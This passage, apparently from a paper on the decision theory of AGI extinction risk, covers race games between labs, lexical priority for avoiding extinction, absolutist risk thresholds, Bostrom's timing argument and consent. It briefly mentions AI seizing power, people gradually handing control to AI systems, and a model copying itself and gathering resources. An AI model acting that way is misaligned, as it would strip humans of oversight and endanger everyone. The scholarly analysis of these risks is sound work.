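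Surreal utilities also give definite answers in the contests. In the effort contest, any ordinary amount of effort brings an infinite expected loss and only a finite gain, so nobody makes an effort. (If players could choose infinitely small efforts, the formula for finite losses would still apply, and with L = ωV two players would run an infinitely small risk of 1/(2 + 2ω).) In the build-or-pause game, a side whose rival is building loses qω whether it builds or pauses. The two losses now cancel, and building is better by (1 − q)V. So surreal utilities can restore a reason to race as well as a reason to hold back.

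Anyone who represents the loss with an infinite number has to choose a particular one, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing ω over ω². The choice matters if probabilities can also be infinitely small. A 1/ω chance of losing ω has an expected loss of 1, so a gain of 2 would justify taking it, but no finite gain would justify the same chance of losing ω².

Surreal utilities also can't support Schell's conclusion, since they make certain extinction a billion times worse than a one-in-a-billion risk of it. Schell's argument depends on every fraction of infinity being equal to the whole, so it fails under any utilities that rank one risk of extinction as worse than another.

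Hájek finds a similar dilemma for Pascal, who thought that nothing could be better than heaven. If heaven is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better and something worth ω² would be infinitely better. This is less of a problem for extinction, because a person can think extinction is infinitely bad and still think that something else, such as endless torture, might be worse.

Capping the loss at a large finite number restores the ranking of risks, the continuity axiom and the contest's single equilibrium. It also lets a government divide a budget between dangers. If AI and pandemics both threatened an infinite loss, any reduction in either risk would be worth any finite sum. Pindyck shows that finite losses can also seem to justify more spending than a government can afford. If avoiding each of twelve possible catastrophes were worth 10 percent of GDP on its own, paying that much for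 each would take 120 percent. With finite losses, though, the government can scale back its spending by comparing how much good more money would do against each danger.

If the loss from extinction is capped, a small enough risk of extinction becomes worth taking for some ordinary benefit. In a particular setting, a large enough cap can avoid this. Hájek makes the same point about heaven, whose reward can be finite if it is large enough to persuade the most sceptical person who gives God any ordinary chance of existing. For extinction, suppose that the options' risks differ by at least d and that the most anyone could gain by taking a greater risk is G. The safest option is then best if the loss from extinction, L, is greater than G/d. With a G of 100 and a d of one in a billion, an L of just over 100 billion is enough.

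Turrini similarly models artificial agents that put their goals ahead of everything else by giving them a finite bonus large enough that success is always better than failure. A large enough finite loss also works when states can only race or pause, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. It fails in the effort contest because players can make the differences in risk as small as they like, so d has no minimum and no finite L stops the race completely.

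## Lexical priority for avoiding extinction

In the effort contest, no finite loss from extinction stops the race completely, and an infinite loss gives players no reason to prefer a small risk of extinction to a large one. Lexical priority solves both problems by keeping the chance of extinction separate from the value of everything else, instead of combining them in a single score.

### A list of expected values

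Nakamura credits Hausner with the first theory of this kind, in 1954. His theory drops the continuity axiom and keeps the rest of expected utility theory. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) explain in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* that a person still has a complete and consistent ranking of gambles, and that the ranking still satisfies independence. This means that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

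Such a person has a list of utility functions, u1, u2 and so on, instead of just one. To compare two gambles, they work out the expected value of u1 for each and choose the higher. If those are equal they compare the expected values of u2, and so on down the list, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. (Infinite disutility fails independence. Winning the prize is better than losing it, but mix each with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and the two tie.)

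Blume and colleagues illustrate the theory with an investor, borrowed from the economist John Chipman, who minimises the probability of ruin and maximises expected wealth only among equally risky gambles. With extinction in place of ruin, the list for a player in a race is:

- u1 is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it dies out, so its expected value is 1 − q.
- u2 is V if the player wins the prize and 0 otherwise.

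| Option | Chance of extinction | Prize if humanity survives | List of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | none | (0.99, 0) |
| B | 2% | V | (0.98, 0.98V) |
| C | 1% | V | (0.99, 0.99V) |

A lexical player ranks C above A and A above B, however large V is. A player with a finite loss L would instead rank B above A whenever L was below 98V.

The ranking does not depend on L, the size of the loss from extinction, even if the second entry includes that loss. Players compare second entries only when the chances of extinction are equal, and then the expected loss from extinction is equal too.

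### The effort contest with lexical players

Lexical players in the effort contest behave like players who break ties between infinite losses by choosing the lowest risk. If they all agree that effort is dangerous, each player's best choice is to make no effort, whatever the others do, so the race ends without the players having to trust each other.

The chance of extinction makes no jump here, since it already shrinks towards zero as a finite L grows. But the expected loss, which stays close to ((n − 1)/n) × V however large a finite L becomes, suddenly disappears. If players who make no effort have equal chances of the prize, the value of the contest to each of them jumps by that amount:

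| Players | Expected loss as L grows | Value to each as L grows | Value to each lexical player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50V | 0 | 0.50V |
| 3 | 0.67V | −0.33V | 0.33V |
| 10 | 0.90V | −0.80V | 0.10V |

So lexical players are not simply the limiting case of very frightened ones.

The last column is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that somebody gets AGI without trying. If AGI takes some effort and any effort is dangerous, lexical players never build it and each gets a payoff of zero.

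The contest result also requires every player to be lexical. If one player is lexical and the other has a finite L, the lexical player makes no effort. The other can then win the whole prize with any effort above zero, and wants to make that effort as small as possible. But there is no smallest number above zero, so the second player has no best choice and the game has no equilibrium. This technicality disappears if effort comes in whole units. Lexical priorities can also eliminate an equilibrium in a game where each player has only two actions, and that problem has no such easy fix.

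### A race with no equilibrium

Suppose a lab is close to AGI and can win safely if its rival leaves it alone. The rival is too far behind to win, but by sprinting it can deny the lab its victory. If both sprint, their haste kills everyone. With the prize set at 1, the payoffs are as follows, the lab's first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Lab sprints | 1, −3 | −L, −2 (extinction) |

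The rival loses 1 if it sprints needlessly, 3 if the lab defeats it, and 2 if everyone dies. It therefore sprints only if it thinks the lab will sprint, while the lab wants to sprint only if the rival does not.

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If both hold back, the lab gains by sprinting. The rival then gains by sprinting too, the lab by holding back, and the rival by holding back again. But players can also choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If the rival sprints with probability r, sprinting is worth (1 − r) − r × L to the lab and holding back is worth 0. These are equal when

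r = 1/(1 + L)

The rival is indifferent when the lab sprints half the time, since it then expects −1.5 either way. So for every finite L there is an equilibrium in which both randomise:

| L | Rival sprints | Lab sprints | Chance of extinction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 99 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.495 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.4995 |

These are the risks that two players run in the effort contest. Counterintuitively, as the lab assigns a greater loss to extinction, it sprints as often as before and its rival sprints less. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of sprinting must keep the other indifferent between sprinting and not sprinting. If the lab assigns a greater loss to extinction, it stays indifferent only if its rival is less likely to sprint.

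Now make the lab lexical. There are two cases to check.

1. The rival sprints with some probability above zero. Sprinting then carries a risk of extinction and holding back carries none, so the lab holds back for certain. But a rival that knows this will hold back too.
2. The rival never sprints. Neither choice carries any risk, so the prize breaks the tie and the lab sprints for certain. But a rival that knows this will sprint.

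Each case contradicts itself, so there is no equilibrium, mixed or otherwise. No value of r can make a lexical lab indifferent.

If labs cared only about survival, a lab would have no reason to change how often it sprints while its rival held back, and the rival would be content to hold back as long as the lab sprinted no more than half the time. Every such combination is therefore an equilibrium. Adding a prize eliminates all of these equilibria, even if the prize is worth only one cent and serves only to break ties.

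Two features of the game look contrived. The first, that the rival would rather see everyone die than lose, isn't necessary. Suppose a double sprint carried only a 10 percent chance of extinction, and the rival valued extinction at −20 and any other result of a double sprint at 0. Its expected payoff from a double sprint would still be −2. The lexical lab would behave as before, because any risk of extinction is enough to stop it.

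The other is that the lab can sprint alone without any risk. If a lone sprint carried any risk, a lexical lab would always hold back, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. But suppose a lone sprint made extinction less likely by one percentage point, because an early win by a careful lab prevented more dangerous projects, while sprinting against a sprinting rival made it ten points more likely. The lab's sprint would then leave the overall risk unchanged when r was exactly 1/11, and the lab would sprint for the prize. At any smaller r it would sprint to lower the risk, and at any larger r it would hold back. If the rival's payoffs stayed the same, its reply would again rule out an equilibrium in every case. An equilibrium can therefore fail to exist whenever the lab's sprint raises the risk against one choice by the rival and lowers it against the other.

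### Which condition fails

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium once players may randomise. The standard proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which makes three demands on best replies:

- Every strategy of the rival has at least one best reply.
- If two strategies are both best replies, so is any mixture of them.
- If a strategy is a best reply all the way along a sequence of rival strategies, it is also a best reply to the strategy that the sequence approaches.

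The lexical lab meets the first two requirements but not the last. Its only best reply is to hold back if the rival sprints with probability 10 percent, 1 percent or one in a billion, but to sprint if that probability is zero. Ordinary expected utility rules out this jump, because the advantage of one action over another changes smoothly with the rival's probability of sprinting and has to pass through zero before it changes sign.

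For the same reason, a very large finite L approximates this game poorly. As L grows, the equilibrium approaches one in which the rival never sprints and the lab sprints half the time, but a lexical lab would always sprint against a rival that never did.

Existence theorems have become much more general since Nash, but they still don't cover lexical players. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) allows any number of players and actions and any jumps in the payoffs, though it uses a broader notion of probability to do so. By "all games" it means those in which each player has a bounded von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and no single function of that kind can represent a lexical player.

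### Published counterexamples

Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* showed that lexical utilities cause trouble even in the simplest case, a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For some years before that, game theorists had believed these utilities would cause no trouble. The mathematician Robert Thrall had called them "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and several well-known writers had repeated the point.

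Fishburn's example has the same cycle as the one between the lab and its rival. Each player has two actions. Player 1's top priority is for both to choose the first action, and the lower priority is for both to choose the second. Player 2 wants to prevent these outcomes, with the same order of priority. If there is any chance that player 2 will choose the first action, player 1 chooses it for certain, so player 2 chooses the second. Player 1 then switches to the second action, and player 2 goes back to the first.

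Player 1 can't even play safe. A cautious player might look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Here the guarantee improves as player 1 makes the first action less and less likely, and then collapses if its probability reaches zero, so no strategy has the best one. Fishburn also gives a game in which both players do have such a strategy and there is still no equilibrium, and concludes that "very little remains of the standard solution theory". (One thing that does remain is that if a game of this kind has several equilibria, they are all equally good for each player.)

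Turrini found the same failure among artificial agents that rank strategies by their probability of reaching a goal and break ties by expected payoff. A game with two actions per player was again enough to produce it.

*Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives the most systematic answer to how common such games are, for two lexical players with finitely many actions. Any equilibrium must also be an equilibrium of the simpler game in which the players care only about their top priority. If every action in that simpler game has a single best reply, all its pure equilibria remain equilibria when the lower priorities are added back. Its mixed equilibria seldom do. A player who randomises is indifferent, on the top priority, between the actions in the mixture. The next priority then breaks the tie, and the player no longer wants to randomise unless the opponent's odds also leave the player indifferent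 on that priority.

Many races therefore have an equilibrium even when players have lexical priorities. Turrini shows that such players can still discard strictly dominated actions, meaning those that are worse whatever the others do, and that if each player then has one action left, those actions form the only equilibrium. This happens in the effort contest among lexical players. A model of trade in *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025) also fails to meet Kakutani's conditions, because its consumers care first about goods and then about whom they trade with. It still has an equilibrium, and the proof starts from the case in which no one trades with anyone else. But an equilibrium may not exist in games of pursuit and evasion, where each side wants to do whatever the other doesn't expect.

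### Substitutes for the missing equilibrium

*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker standard, the lexicographic Nash equilibrium. Under this standard, a player may still be able to gain on a lower priority by changing strategy, as long as the opponent could respond by hurting that player on a higher priority. In the paper's example, both players mix evenly between their actions, which gives one of them 0.3 on the top priority and 0.2 on the next. That player could raise the 0.2 to 0.25 and keep the 0.3 by always choosing one particular action. But the opponent could respond by cutting the 0.3 to 0.1, so the even mixture still counts as a lexicographic Nash equilibrium.

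By this standard, it is stable for both the lab and its rival to hold back. The lab could win the prize by sprinting, but the rival could sprint in response, and then everyone would die. The threat is credible because the rival prefers to sprint if the lab does.

Rass and colleagues justify the concept by pointing out that games are often repeated, so a player who deviates has to expect a reaction. This reasoning fits the security problems they have in mind better than it fits a race to AGI. A rival can react to a lab's sprint only if it notices in time, and the game isn't repeated if the lab wins first.

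Another approach keeps Nash's definition but allows infinitely small probabilities. *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games* (Harremoës, 2009) uses the surreal numbers to show that two-player zero-sum games then have equilibria even with infinite payoffs. The same method works for the race, although it isn't zero-sum. If the lab's loss is ω, the rival sprints with probability 1/(1 + ω), the lab sprints half the time, and both are indifferent. The expected loss is just under a half, as it is for very large finite losses.

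It is hard to say how a rival could sprint with an infinitely small probability. Any real coin or die gives a chance that is either zero or an ordinary positive number, and Rass and colleagues concede that infinitely small probabilities are hard to interpret as frequencies. Setting the loss from extinction at ω also changes the lab's values, because the lab then accepts an infinitely small risk of extinction in return for an ordinary prize. A lab that put avoiding extinction strictly first would refuse that risk, and the contest would still have no equilibrium.

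"Lexicographic Nash equilibrium" also has an older meaning, from Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in which players have ordinary utilities but lexical beliefs. Each player has a main theory of what the others will do and uses back-up theories only to break ties. This works almost in the opposite way to lexical priority for avoiding extinction. If a lab's main theory was that its rival would hold back, and a sprint by the rival was only a back-up theory, the lab would pursue the prize, because it would consider the danger only if its two options were otherwise tied.

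The simplest remedy is to have the players move one after another. If the lab moves first and the rival can see its move, the lab holds back, because a sprint would provoke the rival. The rival then holds back too. If the rival moves first, it sprints. It loses 1 that way instead of 3, because a lexical lab that sees a rival sprinting will always hold back.

### Giving way to bolder rivals

A lexical player concedes whenever resisting would increase the risk of extinction. In the effort contest, a player with L = 999V wins only about 1 percent of the time against a rival with L = 9V, and a lexical player never wins.

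Suppose that one of the two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model is lexical and the other has a C of 1, which is low enough that it races whatever happens. The lexical state pauses, giving up most of its chance of winning to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points. Many people would think that reasonable, but a lexical state would give up just as much to cut the risk by a billionth of a percentage point.

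Rivals who know this can exploit it. They can announce that they will race regardless, and the lexical player will stand aside as long as it believes them. They can also demand payment. In the build-or-pause game with a 10 percent risk, a rival whose loss equals its prize expects 0.8V from building alone, so an offer of slightly more would persuade it to pause. A lexical player would pay that, or any other amount it could afford. Turrini studies games in which players can promise each other such payments before they choose. With three or more ordinary players, any pure-strategy equilibrium remains an equilibrium when payments are allowed. With players who put a goal first, it may not, because a player whose goal is at stake will outbid everyone else. A lexical player might stop a race this way, but the payments also reward rivals for threatening to start one.

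A lexical player stops giving way when resisting would not change the risk of extinction. In the build-or-pause game, this happens when a side is certain that its rival will build. The risk is then the same whether it builds or pauses, so it builds to compete for the prize. Two lexical sides can therefore race each other, but only if each is completely certain that the other will build. If a side sees even a one-in-a-million chance that its rival will pause, pausing is safer, and it will pause however large the prize is.

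### When estimates decide

Two real options almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so in practice a lexical lab ignores the prize and chooses the option with the lowest estimate. Suppose its engineers estimate the risk of one design at 1 percent and of another at 1.0000001 percent. The lab has to choose the first design, even if only the second would cure cancer. For a lab with a finite L of 1,000V, the difference between those risks is worth a millionth of the prize.

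Nobody can estimate the risk from AGI to within a billionth. Yet two labs that have the same values and give lexical priority to avoiding extinction will do opposite things if one thinks sprinting adds a billionth to the risk and the other thinks it removes a billionth. The difference between their estimates may be a rounding error.

A lab could treat risks as equal if they are within, say, half a percentage point of each other, but then its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three plans have risks of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 percent and prizes of 0, 1 and 2. The lab prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because in each case the risks count as equal and the prize is larger. But it prefers the first to the third, because the first has a lower risk and the difference is too large to ignore. The lab therefore has no consistent ranking of the three plans.

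Small differences in safety do the most harm when each player believes its own AI is safer, because a player who gives lexical priority to avoiding extinction must then try to build AGI first, whatever else it loses.

Tan's assumptions show how far this could go. Suppose that the risk falls at a constant rate as research continues and reaches 10 percent after ten years, and that each of two lexical states thinks the other's AI is one percentage point more dangerous than its own at any given date. If one state expects the other to deploy after ten years, it will want to deploy a day earlier, because this adds less than a hundredth of a point to its own risk and prevents the deployment of a system it considers a full point worse. The other state reasons in the same way and plans to deploy a day earlier still. Each state believes that each of its moves reduces the risk, but by the time they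 have worked back to the fifth year the risk is 32 percent, and they continue until they reach the first date on which deployment is possible. States with a finite loss of 100, a prize of 20 and a deployment cost of 10 would stop once the risk passed 55 percent, because rushing would no longer be worthwhile.

Better evidence might end such a race, but no payment could, since neither state would sell its place to a rival it thought more dangerous. Lexical players who agreed about the risks would have almost no reason to compete, because they would all want the safest builder to go ahead, as slowly as safety required. The prize would matter only if two builders were equally safe. If both states accepted a joint test that showed whose system was safer, the state with the less safe system would have every reason to stop.

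## Is any positive risk of extinction unacceptable?

Lexical priority describes how a player might rank options. Many people think everyone ought to rank them that way when the danger is human extinction, and that this settles whether to build AGI. Their argument has four steps:

1. No finite gain can compensate for human extinction.
2. So no gain justifies any positive probability of extinction.
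3. Building AGI carries a positive probability of extinction.
4. Not building it carries none, or a smaller one.

If all four are true, nobody should build AGI, and nobody needs to estimate how bad extinction would be or how likely it is. Schell made much the same argument about nuclear weapons.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts that some risks are small enough to take, but gives an example that shows the appeal of refusing them all. A taxi reaches a drawbridge that has just begun to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing the whole family in the back seat. Anyone sane would refuse. Häggström thinks releasing a dangerous AI model is a worse gamble, because it would endanger eight billion people and nobody has asked them. However, he sees no reason to object to a manoeuvre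 with a fatal risk of 1 in 10³⁰.

### From certain extinction to a small chance of it

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A person can think that no benefit would make up for extinction and still accept a small enough chance of it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to extend an absolute rule from certainties to risks:

- **Zero tolerance.** Any probability of breaking the rule forbids an act, whatever its benefits.
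- **Maximal tolerance.** Only certainty forbids it. Short of that, a large enough benefit can justify the act.
- **A threshold.** Above some probability t no benefit can justify the act, and below t a large enough benefit can.

The argument against AGI depends on zero tolerance for extinction risk. Huemer objects that almost any act has some chance of breaking almost any rule. Someone with zero tolerance for the risk of breaking a promise could never do anything, because any act might break a promise they have forgotten. Häggström similarly argues that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster. The chance is probably greater than 1 in 10³⁰, given that a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Staying at home carries some risk too, so zero tolerance, taken literally, forbids everything.

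A defender can fall back on giving lexical priority to reducing the risk of extinction. This rule always permits some option, but it requires giving up any benefit for any reduction in risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the equivalent rule for moral prohibitions as implausibly fanatical. Stefánsson argues that the precautionary principle, interpreted this way, either permits cycles of choice, leads to paralysis, or gives enormous importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

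Maximal tolerance has the opposite fault. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply, and a large enough prize could justify a 99.9 percent chance of extinction.

One could also narrow the rule to forbid only intentional harm. People can be fairly sure of their own intentions, so zero tolerance would no longer forbid everything. Huemer doubts that this works in general, because someone who intends to harm a person may not know whether that person is innocent. Even if it did, the narrower rule wouldn't forbid building AGI, since developers don't intend to kill everyone.

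### Risks that pass one at a time

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) shows a problem with using a threshold, even though it seems a sensible compromise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting, and your moral code allows you to kill a deliberate murderer but never someone who is endangering others innocently.

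If your threshold is 10 percent and each skier has an independent 8 percent chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15 percent (2 × 8 percent minus 0.64 percent), so you may not shoot both. If the threshold applies only to single acts, you may shoot both with two bullets but not with one bullet that would pass through both.

Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. (The "whether or not" matters. If cutting either wire defuses a bomb and cutting both sets it off, it isn't right to cut the red wire whether or not you cut the blue one.)

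AI developers face the problem each time they release a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks add up:

| Releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
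|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

Even if every release carried only a twentieth of the permitted risk, the cumulative risk would pass 2 percent at the 21st release. These figures treat the risks as independent, which is probably too pessimistic for a series of similar models, since surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe. That evidence is weaker when each model is much more capable than the last.

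The natural fix is to apply the threshold to the total risk. Huemer replies that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller, or 1 in 100,000. A million convictions at that standard would still punish about ten innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one would be over 99.99 percent.

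It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If juries must count one another's risks, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If each jury counts only its own, the standard depends on who happens to be on it. The same problem arises with AI labs. Ten labs that each kept their own lifetime risk to 1 percent would together run a risk of 9.6 percent, and a company could raise its allowance by splitting in two. If all the labs shared one allowance, a reckless lab could use it up before a careful one used any.

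A shared limit still seems more workable for extinction than for trials. Every large court system will punish some innocent people, so the only way to keep that risk low is to have no courts. Humanity could in principle keep the total risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent for a century, and a regulator could divide that risk among developers. The sharp cutoff would still be arbitrary, since a large enough benefit could justify a total risk of 0.99 percent but no benefit could justify 1.01 percent.

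Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, would instead apply the threshold to each potential victim. On their view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than an 8 percent chance of wrongful death. Huemer points out that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. This is always the case with extinction, since every dangerous release threatens everyone alive.

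Huemer's own solution is to give extinction, like everything else, a finite weight, as the contest models do with L. If two projects each offer a gain of V and carry an independent 0.9 percent risk of extinction, and L is 99V, then each project alone has an expected value of about 0.10V. The two together have an expected value of about 0.19V, so they are acceptable both separately and together.

### A ceiling that no benefit can raise

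Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, think absolutists can answer their critics with ordinary expected utility theory. Absolutists can limit the total value of the lesser goods and give the graver loss a negative value larger than that limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then wrong however many lives it would save, but running a risk of up to about 10 percent of doing so can be right if enough lives are at stake.

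Suppose the benefits of AGI can never be worth more than 100 and extinction would be a loss of 9,900. No AGI would then justify a risk of extinction above 1 percent, and an AGI with more modest benefits would have to be safer. Capping the benefits in this way keeps much of what people want from an absolute rule and avoids the paradox of the two skiers. Two projects that are each worth nearly 100 alone are worth at most 100 together, so once one has succeeded there is little reason to take a risk for the other.

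Jones's planner, for whom even infinite consumption justified a risk of at most 7.1 percent when γ was 2, already behaves like this.

A limit on the value of wealth is easier to accept than a limit on the value of lives. Smith gives an example in *How to Model Lexical Priority* where one headache counts as −1, two as −1½ and three as −1¾, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death, which counts as −2. The third person's headache counts for a quarter as much as the first person's, though it hurts just as much. If AGI could cure fatal diseases, the billionth patient would likewise count for almost nothing. A society that already had 99 of the possible 100 units would refuse a risk much above 1 in 10,000, even to save a billion more lives. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) agree in *Absolutism and its Limits* that infinite weights are untenable, but they also argue against such limits.

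I think these replies leave the second step without support.

 A finite weight and a ceiling both allow some positive risk of extinction, and the dispute is then about how much.

### Whether not building is safer

Hardly anyone disputes that building AGI carries some risk, but it matters more whether not building it carries less. A single lab that holds back still faces whatever risk its rivals create. Even if everyone held back, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and natural disasters could still end humanity, and a successful AGI might help prevent them.

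Suppose launching AGI today would carry a 5 percent risk of extinction, each year of safety research would cut the remaining risk by a tenth, and a successful AGI would end all other extinction risks. A planner who cares only about human survival should keep waiting as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than that year's other extinction risks lower the chance of surviving until launch.

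| Background risk per year | Best time to wait | AGI risk at launch | Total risk, including the wait | Time without AGI that brings the same total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 5% | 5% | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 16 years | 0.9% | 2.5% | 25 years |
| 0.01% | 38 years | 0.09% | 0.5% | 47 years |
| None | forever | – | – | – |

If there is any background risk, this planner eventually builds AGI, even though the planner gives no weight to AGI's other benefits. A person who puts avoiding extinction ahead of everything else would do the same. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

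The result depends heavily on the background risk. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and at a constant risk of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a trillion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 0.01 percent a year, and most of the background risk has to come from recent technology. Some of it may come from other people's AI, and an agreement not to build AGI would reduce that part more directly than building AGI first.

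AGI may also fail to end the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) lists several largely separate ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. An AI might seize power, or a small group might use it to do so. States might go to war to stop a rival from getting it. A series of smaller disruptions might end in collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do as they are told. Some of these could happen long after the first AGI. If the yearly risk of extinction were as high after AGI as before it, a planner who cared only about survival would have no reason to build it.

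### The deaths that delay would bring

Even without extinction, about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could save most of the people who would otherwise die. Bostrom's maxipok rule puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, but this paper counts only the interests of people now alive. For them, Bostrom writes, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition.

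The simplest version of the argument needs two numbers. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. The loss L is 40 years and the gain V is 1,360, so the severity ratio is only 0.03. If superintelligence added just 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

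Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lowers the cut-off implied by Bostrom's assumptions from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom also runs versions in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and in these it is usually better to wait longer.

Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

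| Risk if launched today | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years |

Any wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, or 15 percent with discounting. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. If so, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

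One assumption behind these tables overstates the harm of waiting. To give an average of 40 years, the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that death rate and no discounting, the same calculation would end the wait at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. The figure would rise as the people now alive grew older, but it would start much lower.

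The choice to count only existing people matters far more. If only they count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Suppose instead that future lives count equally, and use Pettigrew's figure of 10 billion billion years of human life to come. With the delay, 62 million people would still lose about 1,360 years each, but it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one in 120 million.

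Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focuses on existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In a comment under the online version, Bostrom declines to defend this focus as the correct view all things considered, and calls it one possible part of a more complex view. The paper therefore doesn't show that a 19 percent risk of extinction is acceptable, though it does show that asking everyone to wait for zero risk means asking some people now alive to die sooner than they might have. The argument against AGI has to account for those earlier deaths.

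### Who gets to accept the risk

A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model, and expects that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

Consent is hard to apply to a risk that everyone shares. If each person has a veto, one refusal out of eight billion would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most technological progress. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything short of a veto isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent from a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

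An objection based on consent differs from one based on zero risk. It would allow a 5 percent risk if enough people knowingly agreed to it, and forbid a 0.5 percent risk if they didn't. It still needs some lower limit on the risks that require consent, since everyday acts like crossing a street don't require everyone's permission.

A vote would also divide people by how much they have to lose. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early than people who are young and comfortable. Whichever group lost the vote would face a risk it had rejected, either of extinction or of dying before a cure arrived. The two risks aren't quite morally equal, because most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

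Hansson has proposed a test that doesn't require a vote, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic might pass, since most people who face its dangers also use the roads. The contests in the AGI models fail because the winner takes the prize V while everyone else bears a share of the risk and gets nothing. A developer could come closer to passing by sharing the prize, though that wouldn't reduce the risk.

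### Limits that people have set

The best-known numerical limit is Compton's three in a million, for the chance that an atomic bomb would destroy the Earth. The figure is second-hand, from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Compton's own 1956 memoir gives no figure and sets a stricter condition, that the bombs must never be made unless calculations showed firmly that they could not ignite the air or the sea.

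The project didn't quite meet that standard. Häggström quotes a 1946 report in which three of its physicists found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The Trinity test had already taken place in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged there that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research, but released the model anyway.

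Physicists returned to the question around 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety study used evidence from cosmic-ray collisions in space to set an upper bound of one in 50 million on the risk, though the actual risk could have been far lower. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a risk of one in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. He calculated that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require limiting the risk to about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

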